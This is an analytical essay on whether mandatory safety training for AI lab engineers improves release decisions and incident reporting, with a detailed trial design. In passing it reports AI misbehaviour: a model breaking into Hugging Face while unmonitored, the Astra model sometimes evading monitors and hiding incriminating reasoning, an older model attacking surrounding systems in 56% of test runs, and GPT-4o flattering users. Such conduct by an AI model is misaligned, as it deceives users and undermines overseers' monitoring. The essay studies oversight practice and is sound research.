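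In practice the scheme has looked less voluntary. Later that month OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration also ordered Anthropic to shut down its Fable 5 model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that officials can suspend a product under criteria the public has never seen.

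The White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished in mid-October. A company can't teach its engineers to apply criteria that they aren't allowed to read.

### Where an engineer can affect the outcome

An engineer can still influence a release by choosing the tests, interpreting the results, objecting to the conclusion, or taking her objection to someone above her manager.

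The choice of tests can matter a great deal. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's Astra model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and in the process it found and used two previously unknown flaws. A less careful team might have dismissed the perfect score as memorisation or accepted it without checking.

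A course could teach engineers to look for this kind of problem. But the people who build tests for it are already specialists, and the company would probably ask them to write the course.

Interpreting test results leaves more room for error. OpenAI sets cut-off scores for its automated tests in advance, but the final judgement on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is "holistic". Underestimating a model can also lead staff to remove safeguards that would have caught the mistake. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model that broke into Hugging Face ran without monitoring because the company had underestimated what it could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

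An engineer at Anthropic who disagrees with an assessment has somewhat better access to the decision. The company shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and invites criticism of the drafts. That criticism goes to the CEO with the report, and afterwards to the board and the Trust. However, Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with every release, although Anthropic must publish a separate analysis for a much more capable model. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation.

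Both companies also let staff report breaches of the policy. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and sends its board a quarterly update on them. This helps an engineer who finds that somebody skipped a test, but it helps less if everyone followed the procedure and the CEO then accepted a risk the engineer considers foolish, because the policies allow the CEO to do that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

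One of OpenAI's best-documented release decisions concerned an ordinary product update. On 25 April 2025 the company finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed poor ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April and published a detailed explanation on 2 May.

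According to that explanation, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened another signal that had limited flattery.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mainly in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy before but had no test for it in its release process. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers, launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

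More knowledge might have helped, particularly among the people who interpreted the user approval figures. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, had shown that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. A more flattering model should therefore be expected to win more approval, so users' approval was very weak evidence that the update was safe in this respect. A course could teach this in five minutes. The testers might also have made a stronger case if they had described the fault as sycophancy instead of a matter of tone.

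In November 2025 the New York Times reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found that an update validated users too readily, and that staff had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the report is right, the relevant people understood the problem well enough but lacked the authority to stop the launch.

With a veto, the testers could have blocked the update, but it is unclear whether they would have done so because the model felt slightly off. Testers with a veto would also block some harmless updates. A right to delay a launch for a few days, while someone wrote a test for the suspected fault, would have been much less disruptive, and OpenAI had to withdraw the update within days anyway.

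The company chose to change the rule, promising to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. Of the three remedies, this one would most likely have changed the decision, because managers would have needed a reason to dismiss the testers' doubts. Somebody would still have had to recognise that a strange tone was a behavioural problem and not a question of taste.

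OpenAI's main safety process, the Preparedness Framework, didn't help here because it covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The version published ten days before the launch had also removed persuasion from its scope. Even an engineer well trained in the framework could have correctly concluded that it didn't apply to a flattering chatbot.

### The delay of Astra in 2026

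Tests and expert assessments of Astra gave OpenAI's executives a warning they had agreed in advance to act on. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion only the night before, after several days of testing and assessment.

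OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model on 3 September with extra safeguards, and at first only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

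| | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Testers thought the model felt slightly off | Tests and experts suggested dangerous hacking ability |
| Written threshold for this danger | None | Yes |
| What would justify carrying on as planned | Good scores and approval from users | Evidence that the model was below the threshold |
| Decision | Launch | Pause some work, add safeguards, restrict access |
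| What happened next | Withdrawal began three days after the full launch | Release 27 days after the first announcement |

GPT-4o's testers had to persuade managers that something was wrong, while Astra's testers had only to show that they couldn't rule out a danger the company had already described in writing. An engineer without much influence is far more likely to be heard under the second arrangement.

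The rule wasn't the only difference between the cases, though. The Hugging Face break-in had embarrassed OpenAI a few weeks earlier, and the government was watching. In Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had volunteered its plan to delay. Executives under that much scrutiny might have slowed down even without a written threshold. In addition, all the detailed accounts of their reasons come from OpenAI.

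The rule left a good deal to judgement as well. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some work and continued smaller experiments under tighter controls. That may well have been sensible, but it is not an obvious reading of "halt". The framework also sets no numerical threshold for when safeguards are good enough to release a model.

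Two well-trained engineers could look at Astra's test results and disagree about whether to release it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to try. But Astra was much better at respecting security restrictions. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, the older model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did.

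The delay had a commercial cost for OpenAI. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed, and the company requires it for its most capable training runs. So a developer will sometimes accept such a cost for safety, at least under a clear rule and after a public scare.

### Experiments on developers' ethical choices

Researchers have not tested whether a course changes real release decisions at an AI lab. In the closest experiments, software developers said what they would do in hypothetical cases.

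In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill ran the best-known experiment on whether a code of ethics changes software engineers' decisions. They gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told only some of the participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing. The instruction had no observable effect on participants' answers.

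This is fair evidence that handing developers a code of ethics achieves little. If the two groups were about equal in size, the confidence interval for any one dilemma would have extended roughly 0.3 standard deviations either way, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Reading a code is also a much weaker treatment than a course with practice and feedback. But the test was easier than a real release decision in one respect, because participants had nothing to lose by giving the right answer, while engineers who object to a launch do.

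Research outside computing gives similar results for simple moral reminders. A 2008 experiment found that students cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but the combined results of a replication in 25 laboratories ten years later showed no such benefit. Full courses haven't done much better. In 2009, Ethan Waples and colleagues pooled results from 25 business ethics programmes and found a minimal effect on people's ethical awareness, perceptions and behaviour.

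Helping engineers with a particular task looks more promising. In 2021, Karen Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while they worked with a dataset she had chosen for its ethical problems. Eleven of them also had a datasheet, a document describing the data's origins and limits. Those eleven raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve. The sample is tiny, and an engineer who notices a problem may not stop the product. But the engineers could evidently recognise the problems, and information about the dataset helped them more than general principles had helped McNamara's developers.

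Technology companies have run ethics workshops too, but they have published little about whether the workshops affect decisions. In a 2023 paper, Benjamin Lange and colleagues described more than 50 "moral imagination" workshops at Google, in which engineering teams discussed the values behind their products. They argue reasonably for the method, but they did not compare the later decisions of teams that attended with those of similar teams that didn't, so it is unclear how many products the workshops changed, if any.

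### Training the people who decide

The best argument for training is that objections work better when both sides share a standard. If GPT-4o's testers and managers had all learned that users rate flattering answers more highly, a tester could have raised the problem in one sentence and the managers would have had to answer. Training can also make people more confident that objecting is part of their job, as airlines try to do with junior pilots. Compulsory teaching has apparently affected conduct before, since financial advisers whose licensing exam included more ethics later committed less misconduct.

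All of this suggests that executives should take the course too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten planned releases each have a serious fault and tests reveal it in six. Engineers object to three of those six, and executives act on one of the three objections. If training led engineers to object to all six, and executives still acted on one in three objections, they would stop two releases. If training instead led executives to act on two in three objections, with no change among engineers, they would also stop two, and with both changes they would stop four.

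An experiment on business students offers some direct support. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge (2019) studied 290 graduate students who took a single training session on confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Because of the teaching schedule, some took the training before working on a business case that seemed unrelated, and others took it afterwards. The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Students who had already taken the training were less likely to choose the disastrous option.

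That result is better than those reported for most ethics training, and the students didn't know the case was a test. But their careers weren't at stake, and they faced no pressure from investors or launch dates. The securities-exam study and the medical trials also suggest that gains would be smaller among senior people facing complex decisions.

A company can at least afford to train its decision-makers properly, because at most a few dozen people sit on the relevant committees. They could rehearse difficult releases with a coach, much as teachers in the more successful programmes practised their lessons and got feedback. In 2025, however, OpenAI gave safety drills lower priority in favour of continuous testing of its safeguards. That testing is valuable, but it doesn't give executives practice in hearing bad news shortly before a launch.

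### Commercial pressure and decisions made higher up

The real Challenger decision supports a more pessimistic view. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned against launching because cold weather could make the seals fail. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice, and seven astronauts died. More training for the engineers would probably have made no difference, because they already understood the danger.

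Software engineers describe milder versions of the same problem. David Widder and colleagues collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees for *It's about power* (2023). Even relatively senior engineers often lacked the power to resolve their concerns, and people worried about money or their jobs were less able to object. In the same year, Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed staff responsible for AI ethics at technology companies. These workers struggled to get attention in organisations centred on product launches, and they found ethics hard to defend where managers rewarded measurable results. This resembles what happened with GPT-4o. However, people who agree to be interviewed about ethics may have had worse experiences than most.

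Executives may also have considered the danger carefully and decided to go ahead. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. The company now argues in its policy that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the world may be less safe. One can dispute this argument, but a safety course won't refute it, and some executives would say they support the release because they take the risks seriously.

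AI companies sometimes choose caution despite commercial pressure. Anthropic released a safer version of its most capable hacking model, Mythos, in June 2026, and a senior product manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". OpenAI also delayed Astra. These decisions show that executives have some freedom to be cautious, and better advice from engineers could affect how they use it.

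A more practical worry is that companies could cite their training completion rates in their defence when a release goes wrong. A mandate could then make releases slightly less safe by giving executives an easy way to protect themselves. Regulators could avoid this by refusing to accept training records as evidence that a release decision was sound.

Lawmakers could also give objections more weight. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law from an American advocacy group, would have developers write the conditions for stopping into their safety frameworks, under minimum federal standards. If people disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt further development or deployment until the dispute was settled. Government examiners would check compliance, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

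Training would probably be more useful under such a rule than it is now. An engineer would have to convince the CEO only that there was serious unresolved doubt about a particular safeguard, not that the model was dangerous. But one confused complaint could hold up a release for weeks, so engineers would need to learn what evidence an objection requires, and executives would need to learn how to tell a weak objection from a valid but inconvenient one.

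## What to measure and how to run a trial

A developer could resolve much of this uncertainty by running experiments with its own staff, at least for incident reports, but it would need better data than companies usually collect. Completion rates measure only attendance, and quiz scores come from people who have just read the answers and know they are being tested. Most of the earlier research on security courses that Ho and colleagues summarise relied on quizzes and surveys of university students, and it generally found that the courses worked. Their own study, which measured what hospital staff did, did not reach that conclusion.

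### Why more reports can mean fewer incidents

A count of incident reports seems more promising, because reporting is what the course should teach. But the count depends on two things at once:

reports = number of incidents × chance that staff report each one

The table uses invented numbers for a lab that starts with 20 reports a year.

| | Incidents | Chance of a report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
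| Before the course | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Fewer incidents, more reporting | 80 | 40% | 32 |
| More incidents, same reporting | 160 | 20% | 32 |
| Fewer incidents, same reporting | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Same incidents, less reporting | 100 | 10% | 10 |

In the second row the lab has become safer, yet reports have risen by 60 per cent to 32. The third row has the same number of reports, although the lab has become much more dangerous. A fall to 10 reports would be just as ambiguous. A manager who promises the board fewer reports can most easily keep that promise by discouraging staff from filing them.

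Comparisons between companies can't show on their own whether training prevents incidents. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations, in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. Training may have prevented some incidents, but organisations that train more may also be better run in other ways, and the counts leave out undetected incidents.

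### Planted incidents

A planted incident is a harmless staged event that staff ought to report. The company knows how many it staged, so the share of them that staff report directly measures the chance in the equation. For example, the company could copy the log of a finished training run, add a few lines in which the model appears to delete part of its monitoring record, and put the log in an engineer's queue.

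Software can record whether an engineer opened the log, and if she didn't report the incident, a short interview can establish why. This helps to show whether she failed to notice the incident, failed to recognise it, or was unwilling to report it. The main result should cover every planted incident, including those nobody opened. If a course leads more people to open logs, the trained engineers who open them will differ from the untrained engineers who do, so comparing only those two groups would be unfair.

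Some incidents will be much easier to spot than others, as with the fake emails in San Diego, so trained and untrained engineers have to face the same incidents in the same weeks.

Planted incidents probably overstate how often staff would report a real problem just before a launch. A company is unlikely to stage one in that last week, when a report would be most disruptive and engineers have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. The difference in reporting rates between trained and untrained staff is more reliable than either rate alone.

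A trial should also record several other measures.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report | Hours from when an event becomes visible to the first report | An average leaves out people who never report |
| False reports | Reports that reviewers judge groundless, without knowing who took the course | Staff may stop reporting doubtful cases if managers punish mistakes |
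| Near misses | Reported events that could have caused harm but did not | A rise may mean more danger or more openness |
| Logged objections | Written objections to a test result or a release, with the reply and any change that followed | Staff may log trivial ones to look diligent |
| Release conditions | Limits or extra checks that decision-makers add to a release plan or drop from it | A longer list is not always a safer one |

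The best measure of time to report is the share of all planted incidents that staff report within a fixed period, such as 24 hours, which is California's deadline for the most urgent incidents. Incidents that staff never report count as failures.

False reports need as much attention as missed incidents. Suppose a lab has 1,000 odd-looking logs a year, of which only 20 show a reportable event. Before a course, staff report 30 per cent of the real events and 2 per cent of the harmless oddities, or 6 real reports and about 20 false ones. If the course raises those rates to 45 and 5 per cent, staff file 9 real reports and 49 false ones. The three extra real reports could be worth the 29 extra false ones if each false alarm takes ten minutes to dismiss, but not if each one stops a training run. A company can measure both rates by planting harmless oddities as well as incidents.

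The medical trials offer only a hint that the extra reports were of lower quality. In the five trials that Shalviri and colleagues pooled, total reports rose by a factor of 3.00, while reports in which the drug was a likely cause rose by a factor of 2.48. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

### A trial in teams

The company would randomly assign half its engineering teams to take the course straight away and the other half to take it a year later. Both groups would keep whatever they already get, such as the yearly notice of whistleblower rights. Each engineer would face one planted incident four months after the first group's course and another at twelve months. The gain from training had disappeared after four months among the Spanish doctors but lasted a year among the Portuguese ones, so a single early test could be badly misleading.

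The lottery is essential. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study of 2,000 employees at an American university in which people who had taken security training were more likely to click on a phishing link. The researchers had not assigned people entirely at random, so the trained group may have been different to begin with.

The analysis should count everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to, including people who clicked through the pages without reading. Many staff would do this under a mandate, and excluding them would show only how the course affects conscientious staff.

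A company could instead stagger the course, with a few teams starting every three months in random order. Managers may find this easier to accept, because nobody chooses who waits and every team gets its turn. However, a comparison at twelve months requires teams that have waited a full year, and few would still be waiting by then. A trial with two groups, one of which waits a year for the course, is better for finding out whether the effect lasts.

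If a law has made the course compulsory, the company can't keep an untrained group, but it could still compare a short online module with a session in which engineers practise on altered logs. Legislators could also build a trial into the law by having a randomly chosen half of the teams at each developer start training a year before the rest.

### How many people it would take

The usual formula for comparing two percentages is:

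n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p₁ is the share who report without the course, and p₂ is the share who report with it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so a course with no effect would appear to make a difference, for better or worse, one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so an effect of the stated size would produce a significant result four times in five.

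Suppose 30 per cent of untrained engineers would report a planted incident and the company wants to detect a rise to 45 per cent. The term in square brackets is 0.21 + 0.2475, or 0.4575. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.0225 (0.15 squared) gives about 160 people per group.

The formula assumes that the groups are equal in size, that nobody drops out, that each person faces one incident and that people respond independently. The last assumption fails when the company assigns whole teams by lot, because colleagues share a manager and copy each other's habits. The intracluster correlation, r, is the share of the variation in reporting that comes from differences between teams. If every team has m people, the company must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × r. For teams of eight and an r of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.35, which raises 160 people to 216, or 27 teams.

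| Change to detect | Per group, drawing lots for individuals | Per group, drawing lots for teams of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rises from 30% to 45% | 160 people | 216 people in 27 teams |
| Reporting rises by 6.79 points, from 30% | 753 people | About 1,020 people in 128 teams |
| Reporting rises by 4 points, from 30% | 2,129 people | About 2,880 people in 360 teams |
| Delayed releases rise from 10% to 20% | 196 releases | – |

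The second and third rows use the mean and median gains for doctors in the 2021 Cochrane review. Detecting the mean gain would require more than 2,000 engineers across both groups, and detecting the median nearly 6,000, so several developers would probably have to take part. One large company could run the trial in the first row, but it would detect an effect only if the course were unusually good. The trial could be smaller if hardly anyone reports now. For example, detecting a rise of 6.79 percentage points from 5 per cent takes only about 258 people per group before the allowance for teams.

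The correlation of 0.05 is a guess. At 0.10, the first trial would need 34 teams per group instead of 27, so a company should estimate the correlation in a pilot. The pilot would be too small to show whether the course works. With 50 people in each group, it would reliably detect an increase in reporting only if the rate rose from 30 per cent to at least about 57 per cent.

### Spillover, trust and gaming

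Engineers talk to one another, so some of what trained teams learn will reach the untrained ones. Suppose the course raises reporting from 30 to 45 per cent in trained teams, and word of mouth raises it to 35 per cent in the others. Detecting the 10-point gap would take 373 people per group instead of 160, before adjusting for the grouping of people into teams. Randomising whole departments instead of teams would reduce this spread of information but leave fewer units to compare. At the least, researchers should ask the untrained teams what they have heard about the course.

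Staged events can also damage trust. Studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that phishing tests can add to stress and leave staff tired of warnings, though people who volunteered for interviews mostly liked the tests. Engineers at AI labs may have more to fear. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI's latest firings expose the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is not a neutral source, but an engineer who shares this view could easily take a planted incident for a test of loyalty.

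The company should announce that it will stage test incidents during the year, without giving dates, and keep individual results from managers. It should tell each engineer soon after a test that the incident was staged. News of the test will then spread, so the company should run all incidents of one type within the same few days. Someone in charge of incident response also needs a sealed list of the staged incidents. Otherwise, a planted log could halt a real training run or lead the company to send a false notice to the state.

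Staff who expect drills may dismiss a real incident as a drill, much as Anthropic's models mistook real companies for part of an exercise. Two drills a year per engineer should be infrequent enough to limit this danger, provided staff must report anything suspicious, even if it looks like a test.

Managers will try to score well if their bonuses depend on the results. They could warn their teams about the test, write easy incidents or teach the exact examples in the test. Outsiders should write the incidents and keep them out of the course. The company should publish its trial plan, including the main measure, before the trial starts. Otherwise it could try six measures and announce only the one that improved.

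### Substitutes for release decisions

No developer makes enough releases for a trial that compares how often they are delayed with and without the training. Detecting a rise in delays from 10 to 20 per cent takes 196 releases per group, or 392 in all, and a company with a dozen major releases a year would need about 33 years to make that many. The sample-size formula also treats releases as independent, but the same few executives decide on all of them and would still remember the course when deciding on releases in the comparison group. Delays are also an imperfect measure of whether training improves decisions, because delaying a release is not always right.

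Realistic case exercises can replace some of the missing evidence. Executives and their advisers would each receive files with test results, a draft risk assessment and a launch date, and decide what to do. Some files would contain a serious fault and others would be sound. Half the participants, chosen at random, would do the exercise before the course and half after it, much as the business students did with the disguised Challenger case. Researchers would record whether people found the fault, which further tests they requested and what conditions they set. The sound files matter because a course that taught people to block every launch would otherwise get a perfect score.

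Even these exercises, run at a single company, would detect only large effects. Suppose 40 people take part, each judges five faulty files, and untrained people catch 40 per cent of the faults. If differences in skill between people account for a fifth of the variation, the trained group would have to catch about 66 per cent for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain. Several companies could pool their results to detect smaller effects if they used the same files.

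Participants also know when they are in an exercise, so someone should check real decisions too. Outside reviewers could read the drafts, objections and minutes for each release, without knowing which teams had taken the course. Counting objections has the same weakness as counting incident reports, because the total depends on both how many doubts people have and how likely they are to write them down. More useful measures are the share of objections that received a reasoned answer and the share that changed a test, a date or a release condition.

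A trial could track release conditions, such as OpenAI's early limits on who could use Astra's hacking abilities. Reviewers could compare the conditions in the first draft of a release plan with those in force at launch. A team may drop a condition because new tests made it unnecessary or because it was inconvenient, so reviewers would look for a recorded reason.

### Who could run the trial and publish it

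A company that tests its own course has an interest in the result. Embedded evaluators could plausibly test it instead. These are outside researchers who work inside an AI company with some of the access of an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they could, among other things, speak to employees, check that a company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. It also says there are no standards yet for what information they should see or how they should report their findings.

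Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving access of this kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls within them. These categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team.

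These terms would suit a trial fairly well, because its main results would be a few percentages that contain no information about how a model works. The most likely difficulty is legal privilege, since records of how staff responded to an incident may be part of an investigation run by lawyers.

Anthropic has already used its right to redact. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but the company redacted nothing. That review drew only on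 Anthropic's Risk Report, while the later team saw much more confidential material. How much Anthropic redacts may therefore depend as much on the subject of a study as on the contract.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, which removes a financial motive but leaves the social ties. A lottery and a published plan would make it harder for a friendly researcher to bias the result, but they would not stop Anthropic from ending the trial early. METR also published Kodama and Chen's guide for lab staff. If the course used that guide, METR would be testing its own material, so someone else should run the trial. METR's expertise is mainly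 in testing models, so it would probably need help from people who run workplace trials.

OpenAI's arrangements are less suitable. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will study models, training runs and monitoring rather than what staff do. The pilots are also short. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a six-person team will stay for four months, which is barely long enough to reach a trial's first follow-up. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December, with staff whom OpenAI must approve, though a fuller assessment is planned for early 2027.

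Access to employees is the larger obstacle. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Engineers may well mention a strange log on Slack before they file a form, so a researcher who can't read those messages would miss many informal reports. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

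*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction, that Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research may say so. Reporting rates from planted incidents would meet this condition because they come from records. Interviews about why engineers kept quiet often wouldn't, though they may be the most useful part of a trial when the course fails.

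A regulator could require several developers to take part and publish their results in the same format. But engineers might see a government's planted incidents as a trap, particularly in a state that can fine their employer a million dollars. It would be better for the regulator to order and pay for the trial, promise not to use individual responses in enforcement, and have independent researchers run it. In the United States this would probably require new legislation, since none of the state laws on frontier AI requires a safety course. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is due to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

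### What California's yearly summaries can show

California will soon publish some figures that don't require a trial. From 1 January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must report each year on critical safety incidents, and the state's attorney general must report on disclosures by employees SB 53 protects. Both reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025).

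The summaries should show whether anyone is using the reporting system, and perhaps which kinds of incident are most common. They can't show whether training works, because the state won't know how many incidents went unreported and readers won't be able to compare companies that trained their staff with companies that didn't. The incident figures will also depend on lawyers, who decide whether an event an engineer reported internally meets the legal definition.

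The incident counts may be too small to interpret in any case. If developers reported four incidents in one year and nine in the next, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Reporting zero incidents after a year like 2026 would be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove concealment, because most of that summer's publicly known break-ins may fall outside California's definition of an incident.

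The number of disclosures by employees is even harder to interpret. A rise could mean that the labs have become more dangerous, that staff know the law better, or that they have stopped trusting their managers. A good internal course might reduce the number if engineers who would have gone to the attorney general got a proper answer from their own company first.

### What a trial would cost

The table gives rough costs for a company with 2,000 engineers. The hours are assumptions and should be replaced with a company's own figures.

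| | Staff hours | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour course | 4,000 a year | Attendance only |
| Trial with 432 engineers | About 2,100, once | 1,500 hours to design, run and analyse it, and about 600 for engineers and incident responders to deal with two planted incidents per person |
| Easier report form | 300, once | A shorter form with a link in the tools engineers already use |

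The trial costs about half as much as one year of the course. If it showed that the course was useless and the company dropped it, the savings would cover the trial in a little over six months. At an assumed $300 an hour, the trial costs about $640,000. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in independent evaluation over five years, so the trial would cost about a third of one per cent of what either company would invest in an average year.

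The form could easily produce more extra reports per hour spent than the course. Suppose engineers come across 100 reportable events a year. A course that raises reporting by 15 percentage points would produce 15 more reports, at about 270 hours each. If it raises reporting by only 6.79 points, each extra report takes nearly 600 hours. The form would match the 270-hour figure in its first year if it raised reporting by about 1 point.

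Nobody knows whether compulsory safety training would change what AI lab staff do. Adding questions to a hospital discharge form seemed to help, but Shalviri and colleagues found the evidence too weak to tell whether links in patients' electronic records or a redesigned online form made any difference.

A company could test the course and the new form in one trial by randomly assigning 56 teams to four groups of 14. One group would get the course, one the form, one both and one neither. The company would then compare the 28 teams that had the course with the 28 that didn't, and do the same for the form, using all 56 teams each time. This works as long as the form helps trained and untrained engineers about equally. If the form mainly helps people who already know what to report, the company would need more teams to find that out.
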